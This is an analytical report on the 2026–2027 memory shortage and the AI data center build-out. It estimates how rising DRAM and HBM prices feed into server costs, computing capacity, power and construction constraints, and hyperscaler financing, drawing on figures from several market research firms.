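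Miniaturization also increases memory output less than it used to. At their fastest pace, DRAM makers fitted about 100 times as many bits into the same area every decade, but over the past decade they fitted only about twice as many. Newer production processes still increase output, but the industry now depends more on adding factory space for large increases.

HBM makes the shortage worse because it takes more silicon per bit. It is made of stacked chips, each of which needs room for vertical connections, and one faulty layer can ruin the whole stack. Suppose a wafer, the disc of silicon on which a factory makes chips, yields a third as many bits of HBM as of ordinary DRAM. A company that switches 10 of its 100 wafers to HBM then makes 10% less ordinary DRAM and about 7% fewer bits overall from the same number of wafers.

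A new memory factory often takes three to five years to build and bring up to full production, Deloitte notes. In November 2025, TrendForce (2025) reported that Samsung and SK hynix had little room to expand and that Micron was waiting for an American factory that would not open before 2027. More investment would therefore do little to increase supply in 2026. Deloitte thinks the three companies' combined capital spending could rise by nearly 340% between 2024 and 2027, but new factories will not add much output until 2028, according to TrendForce's *Diverging Memory Market Outlook in 2027 as DRAM Supply Remains Tight* (2026).

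### A small shortage and a large price rise

When chipmakers cannot produce more, prices rise until some customers buy less. Lovelock called demand for AI infrastructure inelastic, and one reason is that memory is only part of what buyers pay for. A cloud company that does not buy memory leaves its accelerators, building and power connection unused. SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* found that hyperscalers would spend more if they could get enough processors and memory.

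A small shortage can therefore cause a large price increase. In March, *Forecast* (Pant, 2026), a Gartner report on the DRAM market, predicted that supply would fall 6.3% short of demand in 2026 and that prices would rise 125%. If that increase is just enough to remove the excess demand, the price elasticity *e* satisfies 2.25^−*e* = 0.937, so *e* is about 0.08. At that elasticity, a 10% price increase reduces purchases by less than 1%.

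The elasticity is only a rough guide, because Gartner may have measured the shortage after some buyers had already given up on buying. TrendForce puts the 2026 shortage at 1% to 2%. Both firms still describe a small shortage and a steep rise in prices.

Pant expected servers to use 38% of DRAM bits in 2026 but bring in 45% of DRAM revenue. Server customers would pay about a third more per bit than other buyers, which gives chipmakers a good reason to serve them first. Pant also expected the shortage to eliminate 7% of the demand for memory in phones and PCs.

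### Prices since 2025

Large customers usually buy memory under contracts and often renegotiate prices with the chipmakers each quarter. Before this shortage, the steepest quarterly increases were around 35%. In the last quarter of 2025, DRAM prices rose 53% to 58%, according to I-Connect007's *AI Architecture Evolution to Drive Memory Market to New Revenue Peak*. The price of DRAM for AI servers then roughly doubled in the first quarter of 2026.

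Price increases have since become smaller. The table shows TrendForce's forecasts for DRAM contract prices. The forecast for the third quarter of 2026 is from TrendForce (2026), and those for later quarters are from EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026).

| Quarter | Change from the previous quarter |
|---|---|
| July–September 2026 | +13% to 18% |
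| October–December 2026 | +10% to 15% |
| January–March 2027 | +5% to 10% |
| April–June 2027 | +3% to 8% |
| July–September 2027 | 0% to +5% |
| October–December 2027 | 0% to +5% |

Flash prices are still rising faster, by 15% to 20% in the last quarter of 2026, according to Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026).

TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) reports that prices for server memory (DRAM) rose 64% in the second half of 2025 and forecasts a further 270% rise in 2026. Server memory that cost $100 in mid-2025 would therefore cost about $607 by the end of 2026. On the same basis, $100 of solid-state drives for data centers would cost about $452.

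In early December, DIGITIMES's *DRAM連漲10個月 2027年伺服器需求佔比衝6成以上* (2026) cited a report by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei that DRAM prices had more than doubled since the end of 2025. That is well below TrendForce's near-quadrupling, but Nikkei may be tracking standard chips, while TrendForce's figure is for server memory.

Even if prices stopped rising on January 1, 2027, memory would cost more on average in 2027 than in 2026, because prices rose so much during 2026. Suppose server DRAM had a price index of 100 at the end of 2025, reached 200 in the first quarter of 2026, and ended the year at 370. Working backward from 370 with the midpoints of TrendForce's quarterly increases gives an average of about 296 for 2026. If the index stayed at 370 throughout 2027, that year's average would be 25% higher than 2026's. If prices instead followed TrendForce's forecast for 2027, it would be 34% to 51%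 higher. These estimates are approximate because they apply quarterly forecasts for DRAM in general to server DRAM.

HBM prices could rise faster. TrendForce expects contract prices to increase 70% to 140% in 2027. In November it gave a range of $3 to $5.50 per gigabit, or $24 to $44 per gigabyte, for HBM4, the latest generation. At those prices, the HBM in a 288-gigabyte accelerator would cost $6,900 to $12,700, and the HBM in a rack of 72 such accelerators would cost about $0.5 million to $0.9 million.

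Not every customer pays the market price. *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* (蘇, 2026) reports that some long-term agreements keep server DRAM within an agreed price range, so those prices have risen more slowly than average. Nvidia pays far less for DRAM than hyperscalers do, according to SemiAnalysis, as cited in Tom's Hardware's *Memory will consume 30% of hyperscaler AI data center spending this year* (2026). AMD has no such discount and generally puts more memory in its accelerators, so higher prices hurt it more.

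Memory can remain hard to get even when its price rises more slowly. *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) reports that industry sources expect leading manufacturers to supply 30% to 50% less DRAM over the next two to three quarters. That cut may apply to the supply left for customers with less bargaining power. It can hardly apply to total production, since TrendForce expects the supply of server DRAM and HBM to grow 27% in 2027.

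### Fewer phones and PCs

Phone and PC makers are less able to absorb the cost. In February, Gartner forecast that PC shipments would fall 10.4% in 2026 and smartphone shipments 8.4%. IDC expected declines of 11.3% and 12.9%, respectively. Tom's Hardware's *2026 will bring sharpest PC declines in over a decade* (2026) reports both forecasts and Gartner's estimate that PC prices would rise 17%.

If 10.4% fewer PCs sell at prices 17% higher, total spending on them rises about 5%. This helps explain why Gartner expects spending on all devices to grow in 2026 while people buy fewer of them. Because Gartner counts AI phones and PCs as AI infrastructure, expensive memory adds to the $2.4 trillion through those devices as well as through servers.

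The cheapest PCs and phones are affected most. Gartner expects PCs under $500 to disappear by 2028, and IDC doubts that phones under $150, which sold more than 360 million units in 2025, can remain viable at that price. Businesses are likely to keep their existing PCs 15% longer, and consumers 20% longer. Hobbyists who build their own computers pay the higher memory prices directly. A 32-gigabyte memory kit that cost $100 to $200 in October 2025 averaged about $675 in the United States by late November 2026, according to *RAM Prices in 2027* (Pritchard, 2026).

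TrendForce expects phone and notebook shipments to fall again in 2027. Chipmakers are moving production to server memory, so PC makers may get even less DRAM than in 2026.

### Memory's share of the cost

Deloitte estimates that memory makes up about a quarter of the cost of the parts in an AI server rack. The estimate covers a few high-end systems and uses Morgan Stanley data from news reports, including ones on Tom's Hardware. Deloitte also says that hyperscalers will spend roughly 30% of their data center investment on memory in 2026 and 36% in 2027, citing an April LinkedIn post by SemiAnalysis. SemiAnalysis put the share at about 8% in 2023 and 2024.

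The estimates are hard to reconcile. According to Deloitte, servers account for about 60% of the cost of building a typical large AI data center. If memory makes up a quarter of server costs, it would be 15% of the total, half of SemiAnalysis's figure. Hyperscalers also buy storage and ordinary servers, which can contain a lot of memory, but it is unclear whether these purchases are large enough to explain the difference.

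SemiAnalysis expects memory to make up more than 30% of spending on Nvidia's systems by the end of 2026 and more than 40% during 2027, according to *SemiAnalysis Is Right About Memory. AI Economics Will Decide the Winners* (Castellano, 2026). If the cost of the other parts stayed the same, a rise from 30% to 40% would make the whole system about 17% more expensive (0.70 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 1.17). Some of that increase would pay for more memory in each system rather than for higher memory prices.

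TrendForce's estimate that memory will take 68% of major cloud companies' capital spending in 2027 already looked too high next to Alphabet's budget. It is also hard to reconcile with TrendForce's own figures of 47% for 2026 and 50% growth in total capital spending in 2027. If the companies spent $100 in 2026, $47 would go to memory and $53 to everything else. In 2027 they would spend $150, with $102 going to memory and $48 to everything else. Combined spending on accelerators, buildings, networking and power would have to fall 9% during a construction boom, which is very unlikely.

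A reasonable estimate of memory's share of an AI server's cost is therefore 25% to 40%, with the lower half of that range more likely at 2026 prices.

### From memory prices to server prices

If the other parts cost the same and the server maker passes on the extra cost dollar for dollar, the calculation is simple:

rise in server cost = memory's share of the cost × rise in memory prices

If memory makes up 25% of a server's cost and doubles in price, the server costs 25% more. The 81% growth in spending that Gartner forecasts would then buy about 45% more servers, since 1.81 ÷ 1.25 is about 1.45. The table shows how the result changes with other assumptions.

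| Memory's share before the rise | Rise in memory prices | Rise in server cost | Extra servers for 81% more money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 40% | 10% | 65% |
| 25% | 70% | 17.5% | 54% |
| 25% | 100% | 25% | 45% |
| 40% | 40% | 16% | 56% |
| 40% | 70% | 28% | 42% |
| 40% | 100% | 40% | 30% |

Forecasts for 2027 have the price of HBM rising 70% to 140% and the price of other memory rising 40%. If each accounts for half of a server's memory cost, memory as a whole becomes 55% to 90% more expensive. If memory is 25% to 30% of the server's cost, the server then costs about 14% to 27% more, and the spending Gartner forecasts would buy 43% to 59% more servers of the same kind. The equal split is an assumption, and the price of a server with a larger share of HBM would rise more.

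The price of a single product, Nvidia's B200 server, gives some idea of the effect so far. In April, SemiAnalysis expected it to rise by up to 20% by the end of 2026, largely because of memory. That is a small increase for a year in which server DRAM nearly quadrupled in price, but memory was a much smaller part of the cost when the shortage began. If memory is 8% of the cost, a 250% increase in its price adds only 20% to the total. The same percentage increase adds far more now that memory's share is larger.

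Microsoft's budget suggests an effect of similar size. According to TrendForce, higher component prices added $25 billion to the company's outlook, raising it by 15%, from $165 billion to $190 billion. Other components besides memory have also become more expensive, though, and the budget also covers land and buildings.

Higher memory prices can take months to reach server buyers. Manufacturers buy parts before they assemble a server, so some servers sold in early 2027 will contain memory bought in 2026. Long-term contracts add to the delay. Part of the 2026 price increase will therefore show up in server prices in 2027, even if memory prices level off.

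Markups can make the final increase larger than the formula suggests. A supplier with a gross margin of about 71%, like Nvidia's, has to charge roughly $3.50 more for every extra dollar of cost to keep that margin. TrendForce says expensive memory gives Nvidia and other suppliers more justification for raising their prices. They could also accept a lower margin and pass on less of the increase to customers.

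To limit the cost, cloud companies could order servers with less ordinary DRAM, and designers could put less HBM in future accelerators. Some of those machines would do less work as a result.

### Newer servers cost more for other reasons

TrendForce expects AI server shipments to rise almost 36% in 2027 and revenue from them to rise 92%, according to 金融界's *TrendForce：预计2026年全球CSP资本支出总额逾9570亿美元 明年续增60%* (2026). The average AI server would therefore cost about 41% more than in 2026, and this increase would account for slightly more than half of the revenue growth.

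TrendForce attributes the higher prices mainly to shortages of key parts, above all memory. But if memory adds 14% to 27%, as calculated above, another 11% to 24% must come from something else. One likely cause is the switch to more powerful machines. If a new rack costs twice as much as an old one but does three times the work, the average price per rack rises while the price of a given amount of computing falls by a third.

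TrendForce expects racks from Nvidia's new Vera Rubin generation to cost about twice as much as those from the GB300 generation, according to 金融界's *集邦咨询：英伟达(NVDA.US)AI机柜产品世代交替 预估2027年NVL72产值贡献可突破7100亿美元* (2026). TrendForce also forecasts that shipments of Nvidia's 72-accelerator racks will grow by more than 50% in 2027 and that their total value will more than triple to over $710 billion.

This August forecast does not fit well with the October one. A 214% increase to $710 billion implies about $226 billion for these racks in 2026. Subtracting the rack figures from TrendForce's October totals of $479 billion and $920 billion leaves $253 billion for all other AI servers in 2026 and $210 billion in 2027. That decline would be surprising because Google and Amazon are installing more of their own chips, so the October forecast is a better guide to average prices.

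Other forecasters expect fewer servers. *AI computing power propels tech sector to US$30 trillion* (Lee, 2026) reports that Taiwan's Market Intelligence & Consulting Institute expects AI server shipments to grow 17.8% in 2027, to 5.4 million. For spending to grow 81%, as Gartner expects, the average price would then have to rise 54%, compared with 33% under TrendForce's shipment forecast. Some of the disagreement may come from how each firm counts servers, because a rack that works as one machine can contain many of them.

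Sales growth in 2026 had a similar mix of causes. IDC found that revenue from all servers, AI or not, grew 52% in the second quarter while the number sold grew 15.4%, so revenue per server rose about 32%. Part of that increase came from a shift from ordinary servers to expensive AI servers. Dell's revenue from AI-optimized servers doubled in the three months to July. EconoTimes reports that Dell attributed this mainly to selling more units and partly to higher prices.

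### Could memory explain the whole increase?

In August, Gartner forecast that worldwide memory revenue would rise by $238 billion in 2027, equal to about 55% of the $430 billion increase it expects in spending on AI-optimized servers. But the $238 billion also includes memory for phones, PCs and ordinary servers, and some of it comes from selling more memory rather than from higher prices. Higher memory prices alone are therefore unlikely to explain the growth in AI server spending.

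Spending on server memory could rise by more than the $238 billion, however, if servers also take some of the memory that other customers now buy. Pant put servers at 45% of DRAM revenue in 2026, and DIGITIMES reports that they will account for more than 60% of DRAM demand in 2027. If those shares applied to all memory revenue, spending on server memory would rise from about $377 billion to $645 billion. That $268 billion increase exceeds the growth of the whole memory market but is still well below $430 billion.

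Gartner's memory forecast may also be out of date. In April, Gartner (2026) expected memory revenue of $748 billion in 2027, and by August it had raised that figure by 44%. Its server forecast is almost three months newer than the August figure. TrendForce's price forecasts imply that server DRAM will cost 34% to 51% more on average in 2027. That is hard to reconcile with total memory revenue growing only 28%, unless flash prices fall or contracts hold prices down. If Gartner has raised its memory forecast since August, memory could explain more of the growth in server spending.

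Markups weaken the comparison further. If suppliers charged an average of $1.80 for every extra dollar they spent on memory, an extra $238 billion spent on memory would add $430 billion to server spending. The shipment forecasts are better evidence that memory is not the only cause. They range from 18% to 36% growth, and at least some of the additional spending must be for those extra machines.

### When could prices fall?

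In April, Gartner called memflation "profound" but "not perennial" and said it expected no meaningful relief until late 2027. In October it predicted that the effect would last through 2027 and that hardware prices would then stabilize, according to 凤凰网's *Gartner：2027年全球IT支出将首破7万亿美元 AI基础设施和内存涨价是两大推手* (2026). The market research firm Counterpoint expects memory prices to stabilize sooner, around the middle of 2027. TrendForce thinks that flash supply will ease in the second half of the year, and that DRAM contract prices will level off in late 2027 and fall in 2028.

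Deloitte expects tight supply and high prices to last until 2029 or even 2030 if hyperscalers keep buying. This is partly compatible with Gartner's forecast, because prices could stop rising in late 2027 and still be several times higher than in 2025. Memory chipmakers also expect a longer shortage, but they benefit when worried customers sign long contracts.

The dispute makes little difference to server prices in 2027. Even Gartner's date for memory prices to fall is near the end of the year, and cheaper memory would take time to reach finished servers.

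Patel and colleagues found that earlier memory booms usually turned into downturns within one or two years, because high profits led companies to build factories that opened just as demand slowed. During the Windows PC boom of 1993 and 1994, gross margins at the leading suppliers rose well above 50%. Companies announced about 50 new chip factories in 1995 and 1996, and DRAM prices fell by more than 60%. Manufacturers keep running their factories in a downturn as long as sales cover their cash costs, which adds to the oversupply.

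Some of the same conditions exist now. Memory makers are investing heavily, and many of their new factories will reach full production at about the same time. Customers may again be ordering the same chips two or three times over, as they did during the pandemic. TrendForce has warned that some cloud companies are spending more cash than they bring in, and that expensive memory could eventually affect their investment plans.

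Patel and colleagues nevertheless expect this boom to be larger and longer than earlier ones. Density is improving slowly, so suppliers cannot increase output as quickly as they did in the 1990s, and far fewer suppliers remain to start a price war. HBM will also continue to take up wafers that could have produced ordinary DRAM. These are good reasons to expect supply to recover slowly, but they are weaker reasons to expect the boom to last if demand for AI servers drops.

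If memory were 30% of a server's cost and its price fell 60%, the server would cost 18% less. Spending on servers could then fall well short of a forecast like Gartner's even if companies bought as many as forecast. If memory became cheaper because cloud companies had canceled orders, both spending and the number of servers bought would fall.

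## How much computing would the money buy, and can it be installed in 2027?

Data center builders measure capacity in gigawatts (GW) of electrical power. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Converting Gartner's $957 billion of AI-optimized servers into gigawatts gives a rough idea of the buildings and electricity they would need.

### What a gigawatt costs

Deloitte estimates that a one-gigawatt AI data center costs about $38 billion, with servers making up about 60% of that. At $22.8 billion of servers per gigawatt, $957 billion would buy the servers for about 42 GW of data centers.

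Deloitte took both numbers from Epoch AI, but they measure different things. In Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, the $38 billion is the up-front cost of building and equipping the site. The 60% is the servers' share of the total cost of ownership, which also includes electricity, staff and other running costs.

Epoch AI puts that total at $8.5 billion a year. It converts the purchase price of servers into an annual cost by multiplying it by 0.24, which reflects how long servers last and the return investors expect. The purchase price is therefore about 0.60 × $8.5 billion ÷ 0.24, or $21 billion. Deloitte's mix-up makes little difference, since $957 billion would buy enough servers for 45 GW instead of 42.

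The choice of server matters much more. Epoch AI's model assumes racks from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, but many of the servers sold in 2027 will be from the newer Vera Rubin generation. According to *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?* (卜, 2026), the research firm Bernstein estimated in June that a Rubin rack would cost about $9.1 million and draw 220 kilowatts. Memory and storage make up about $3.2 million of that cost, at the prices Bernstein expects. At 220 kilowatts each, the racks alone would cost about $41 billion per gigawatt.

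These figures are per gigawatt of IT power, which covers the computing equipment but not the cooling. Bernstein's own total of $47.3 billion is per gigawatt of site power, which also covers cooling and other overheads. Of that total, $32.3 billion is for racks, which use about 78% of the site's power, and the other $15 billion is for the building, land and electrical equipment.

The chairman of Foxconn, which assembles many of Nvidia's servers, also gave a figure of $47 billion, according to 董's *鸿海董事长：每1GW Vera Rubin数据中心，资本开支高达470亿美元*. He was citing the same rack count and price, 3,557 racks at $9.1 million each, so his figure is not independent support.

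The table shows how much IT capacity $957 billion would equip at each price. Bernstein's Blackwell figure is calculated from its total of $40.5 billion per gigawatt, assuming the building costs the same as for Rubin and the racks use the same share of the power.

| Estimate | Server cost per GW of IT power | Capacity filled |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, Blackwell | $21 billion | 45 GW |
| Deloitte's version of Epoch AI's estimate | $22.8 billion | 42 GW |
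| Bernstein, Blackwell | about $33 billion | 29 GW |
| Bernstein, Rubin | about $41 billion | 23 GW |

Bernstein's costs are higher even for Blackwell, partly because it includes networking and storage in the price of a rack.

### From servers sold to servers running

Shilov reports that Rubin brought in $20 billion in its first quarter of sales, about 19% of the $107.6 billion in data center revenue that Nvidia announced for the period. Rubin's share should rise during 2027, but companies will also buy older Nvidia systems and chips from Google, Amazon and AMD. If half of the $957 billion is spent on Rubin and the other half buys capacity at $21 billion to $33 billion per gigawatt, the money would buy a total of 26 to 34 gigawatts.

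Not all of the computing bought in 2027 would start running that year. Epoch AI's estimate of computing in use assumes that chips start running about three months after they are sold. On that assumption, servers that start running in 2027 would be bought between October 2026 and September 2027. If spending grows 81% a year, purchases in that period would be about 14% smaller than purchases in calendar 2027, which lowers the range to 22 to 29 GW.

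Some new servers will also replace old ones, though probably not many. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that the last two years of shipments make up most of the world's AI computing, so retiring older chips has little effect on the total. Bernstein expects operators to keep old GPUs running for as long as computing is scarce, unless shutting them down is the only way to get power for new ones. A reasonable estimate for the net increase in 2027 is 20 to 30 GW of IT capacity.

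That would be a large addition to existing capacity. In November, Epoch AI used satellite images and permits to count 15.7 GW of IT capacity at 99 AI data centers. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that in September its database covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing. If the 99 sites hold the same share of the world's AI power capacity, the total is about 36 GW, and 2027 would add between 55% and 85% to it. The true total could be lower, because the 13 sites added since September have probably raised the database's coverage.

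### Are enough data centers under construction?

SemiAnalysis has published the most optimistic detailed forecast. In *Datacenters 2027*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026) forecast that the world will add more than 50 GW of data center capacity in 2027, about as much as it had built in total by the end of 2024. They count 60 GW under construction. Just 40 of the campuses are due to add over 24 GW in 2027, and most of these campuses are more than half finished, with cooling and electrical equipment already in place outside. Companies have signed almost $1 trillion of binding data center leases this year.

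Brad Gerstner of the investment firm Altimeter thinks only about 25 GW will open. He was responding to an earlier SemiAnalysis forecast of 43 GW. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues dismiss his number as a hunch. They base their own forecast on observed construction, and the 40 campuses alone would provide nearly as much as Gerstner expects in total. But SemiAnalysis sells the data behind the forecast, and a site more than half finished in October 2026 can still open late.

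Other figures are lower but less useful for 2027. *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed* (Arnold, 2026) gives BloombergNEF's figure of more than 23 GW of IT capacity under construction. That figure appears to date from September 2025, so it misses a year of new projects. The Foxconn chairman cited a forecast that computing would need almost 18 GW of new power a year through 2030, but this is a six-year average, and individual years could be much higher or lower.

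The SemiAnalysis forecast is well above the 20 to 30 GW that Gartner's server spending would fill. Part of the gap consists of ordinary data centers, and SemiAnalysis may measure capacity differently. Money is a further reason to doubt that AI servers will fill all 50 GW in 2027. Building and equipping that much would cost $1.9 trillion at Epoch AI's price and almost $2.4 trillion at Bernstein's, while TrendForce expects nine of the largest cloud companies to spend $1.53 trillion. (The match with Gartner's $2.4 trillion is a coincidence, since Gartner leaves out buildings and includes phones.)

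The server price is the assumption most likely to be wrong in the original estimate of 42 GW, because it is too low for 2027. The estimate would appear to agree with the SemiAnalysis forecast, but only because the low price lets the same money buy more capacity. At more realistic prices, the world could finish more data center space in 2027 than it can fill with AI servers. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues consider that possible themselves, and think processors and memory could replace buildings and power as the main limit in 2027 or 2028.

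### More computing for each dollar

A gigawatt of new servers also does more computing than a gigawatt of old ones. The table shows Bernstein's comparison of the two Nvidia generations. An exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second.

| | Blackwell | Rubin | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exaflops per rack | 0.72 | 2.52 | 3.5× |
| Exaflops per gigawatt of site power | 4,269 | 8,960 | 2.1× |
| Exaflops per $1 billion spent on the site | 105.5 | 189.3 | 1.8× |

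The gain per rack is the largest because a Rubin rack uses much more power. A current Nvidia rack draws 120 to 140 kilowatts, according to Quartz (2026), while Bernstein's figure for a Rubin rack is 220 kilowatts. The gain per dollar is about 1.7× excluding the price of the building, since the racks became more expensive and the building did not.

Nvidia made a far bigger claim in July, when it said Rubin produces about 10 times as many tokens per megawatt as Blackwell, at a tenth of the cost per token (Hsiao, 2026, *Nvidia details AI rack strategy with Vera Rubin NVL72*). This is a seller's figure for running models, and it does not apply to every kind of AI work. Still, inference can improve faster than raw arithmetic because generating tokens depends heavily on memory speed. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its arithmetic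 capacity grew 2.6-fold.

Amazon reports a smaller improvement in its own chips, with Trainium3 offering 30% to 40% better performance for the price than Trainium2 (Mytton, *AI data center energy in 2026*).

Epoch AI measures total capacity in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024. It estimates that chipmakers had sold the equivalent of 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. If that total grows 2.6-fold in 2026, it will reach 52 million, with 32 million added that year.

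Server spending rises 81% in 2027. If all of it went to Rubin, each dollar would buy about 1.7 times as much computing as it does on Blackwell. If only half went to Rubin, and higher memory prices cut what the other half bought by about 20%, a dollar would buy about 1.2 times as much on average. Across these two cases, sales in 2027 would be 70 to 96 million H100-equivalents, and the world's total would grow 2.3-fold to 2.9-fold.

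A check based on power gives a lower range. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest AI data center, and Microsoft's site in Atlanta both have about 1.2 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt of IT power. With Bernstein's 2.1× gain, a Rubin site would have about 2.5 million per gigawatt. If new capacity in 2027 averages halfway between those figures, 20 to 30 GW would add 37 to 56 million H100-equivalents to the about 41 million running at the end of 2026. Total running capacity would then be 1.9 to 2.4 times as large.

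Together, the two methods suggest growth of roughly 1.9-fold to 2.9-fold in 2027, most likely a little under 2.5-fold. Epoch AI finds that the new computing added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with about 6-fold in 2023. The forecast spending would therefore keep growth near its recent pace, and even that depends on Rubin delivering what Nvidia promises.

### Chip factories and packaging

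An accelerator starts as a processor made on a silicon wafer, most often by the Taiwanese company TSMC. A packaging line then joins the processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory with thousands of tiny connections. A shortage of any one of processors, memory or packaging capacity limits how many accelerators can be finished.

TSMC has said a new chip factory takes two to three years to build. Production in 2027 therefore depends almost entirely on factories that already exist or are nearly finished. Packaging lines take less time to add, and companies can also make more AI chips in existing factories by using capacity that would have gone to phone chips.

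Output is still growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which helps Google produce its custom chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, roughly 65% more than in the previous quarter. Because the newer chips are more powerful, the total computing power shipped doubled. One quarter during a change of models doesn't establish a trend, but this growth would be hard to explain if packaging capacity had already reached a fixed limit.

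A parts shortage held back Nvidia's sales forecast, which suggests that parts supply is a tighter limit. Bernstein also warns that a shortage of memory for Rubin's CPUs could limit shipments. Nvidia might respond by selling racks with less of that memory and letting customers add more later.

### Grid connections, turbines and transformers

Most large countries have enough electricity available. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts 30 GW at about 5% of American generating capacity and 2.5% of China's. But a data center needs its power in one place, so the local utility may have to build new lines and a substation first. *Are data centres being announced too fast for the grid* (Haddow, 2026), a sponsored article in a power industry magazine, identifies grid connections as the main bottleneck through 2030.

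Connecting a data center to the grid can take longer than building it. The largest AI sites go from empty land to operation in less than two years, according to Epoch AI. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that a typical US power plant completed in 2023 had applied for its grid connection about five years earlier. That figure covers power plants, not electricity customers such as data centers, but both can depend on the same new transmission lines.

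Buyers of electrical equipment also face long waits. The consulting firm Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for a large power transformer at 128 weeks in mid-2025. At that pace, a transformer arriving at the end of 2027 would have been ordered in the summer of 2025. At the end of 2025, GE Vernova, one of the largest makers of gas turbines, had orders and reservations for about 80 GW of turbines, or four years of production at its target of 20 GW a year.

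These items are a small part of the budget. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* gives Bernstein's estimates from 2025, in which generators and turbines make up about 6% of a data center's cost and transformers about 5%. But a missing transformer can keep tens of billions of dollars of servers switched off.

That imbalance explains why many builders generate their own power. Bernstein estimates that the equipment and buildings at a one-gigawatt Rubin site depreciate by about $7.9 billion a year, or about $660 million a month. Electricity costs about $1.3 billion a year at a high price of 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, a figure Mujtaba (2026) also reports in *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. Paying double for electricity for a year would therefore add about as much cost as leaving the site idle for two months. If on-site gas turbines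 get a data center running six months sooner, they are worth buying even when their power costs far more than the grid's.

Builders who generate power on site still face a queue for turbines, though they can use smaller engines, fuel cells or batteries instead. They can also choose locations where power is easier to get. Texas has 15 of the sites in Epoch AI's database, compared with 7 each in Ohio and Virginia.

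### Workers, permits and local opposition

The labor shortage is in construction, since running a data center takes few people. Bernstein puts the staff of even the largest at 8 to 10, which seems low. Electricians and pipefitters are especially hard to find, because a gigawatt site needs many of both for a short time, often far from a big city. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that builders complain of workers who do not show up and suppliers who deliver late. One response is to build sections in a factory and assemble them on site, which moves some of the work to places with more workers.

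Epoch AI assumes that a data center begins operating about 150 days after its roof is complete, because builders typically need that long to fit out the interior, install racks and connect the network. A data center that is to open by the end of 2027 should therefore have its roof by early August of that year.

Local opposition takes longer to affect the supply of data centers. Residents object to noise, water use, gas turbines and higher electricity bills. In *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting*, Korolov (2026) found that many jurisdictions around the world had already paused data center approvals or construction. SemiAnalysis argues that these moratoriums matter less than people think. That is probably right for 2027, because most sites due that year already have their permits and are under construction. A ban on new permits in 2026 would mainly reduce the capacity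 that opens in 2028 and later.

### How many projects are late?

*Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) reported in July that as much as half of the capacity due in 2026 could be delayed. KRDO's *Tech companies need more data centers* (2026) claims more broadly that companies have delayed or canceled nearly half of all planned projects. The second claim is weak evidence about 2027, because a supplier to the industry seems to have written the syndicated article it comes from, and because a planned project can be little more than land and an application for power.

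SemiAnalysis disputes the claim about 2026 but agrees that delays are common. It says it has identified many itself, including one at an Oracle site in New Mexico in April. But some of the biggest projects are growing fast. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had 0.3 GW in operation in April, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, and 0.8 GW in Epoch AI's November count.

A data center delayed from November 2026 to March 2027 adds to the capacity installed in 2027 instead of 2026. Delays therefore reduce the 2027 total only if more capacity slips into 2028 than arrives late from 2026. That is quite possible even if builders get no worse at meeting deadlines, because far more capacity is under construction than a year ago.

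### Which limits would lower spending?

A server counts in Gartner's forecast when a company buys it, even if it sits in a warehouse. Shortages of buildings, power and workers therefore reduce computing in use before they reduce spending. In November 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said his company risked having chips in storage that it could not plug in, because it lacked finished buildings close enough to power.

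If the total number of chips ever sold is growing 2.6-fold a year and each chip takes three months to install, about 80% of them are running at any given time. If installation takes six months, only about 62% are. An extra three months of delay across the industry would therefore cut the computing in use at the end of 2027 by about a fifth, while Gartner's spending figure for the year might not change at all.

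However, companies will not store servers indefinitely. A server loses value in storage, and the next generation may do twice the work with the same power. A buyer who expects a site to open a year late has good reason to order later and get newer machines. Delays would lower spending in 2027 mainly if they are long.

Leased buildings are a partial exception. A company can record a long lease as capital spending when the building becomes available, so a delay immediately lowers the company's reported spending, as happened at Microsoft this year. Such delays would affect Gartner's total less because it excludes buildings.

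Shortages of chips, packaging and memory directly limit how many servers can be sold. Spending may fall by less than the number of servers, however, because buyers competing for them push up the price. Gartner's $957 billion forecast could therefore be right even if companies install much less computing than they had planned.

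## Who finances the spending, and could it earn its cost back?

A company pays for a server long before the server earns back its price. The largest buyers used to cover that gap with cash from their existing businesses, such as advertising, software and online shopping. The US Federal Reserve said in a November report that their strong cash flow had limited their need to borrow until this year, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026).

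S&P Global Ratings expects all six companies it follows to have negative free operating cash flow in 2026 and 2027, with no recovery until 2029, according to Gibson. Free cash flow is the money left from operations after capital spending. When it is negative, a company has to borrow, sell shares or use up savings. 王 found that three of five large technology companies were already in that position after the July–September quarter.

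Brill (2026), in *Who pays for the AI revolution?*, expects the hyperscalers' combined free cash flow to reach a low of about −$200 billion in 2027. If the four largest buyers spend $1 trillion that year, as Fitzgerald expects, cash from their own operations would still cover roughly 80% of it.

### Bonds and private loans

Brill, who manages corporate bond investments at Invesco, gives how much each company has borrowed through bonds in 2026. The table is in billions of dollars, and the totals are calculated from the other columns.

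| Company | Dollar bonds | Bonds in other currencies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 63 | about 36 | 99 |
| Alphabet | 45 | about 35 | 80 |
| Meta | 25 | – | 25 |
| Oracle | 25 | – | 25 |
| Microsoft | 0 | – | 0 |
| **Total** | **158** | **71** | **229** |

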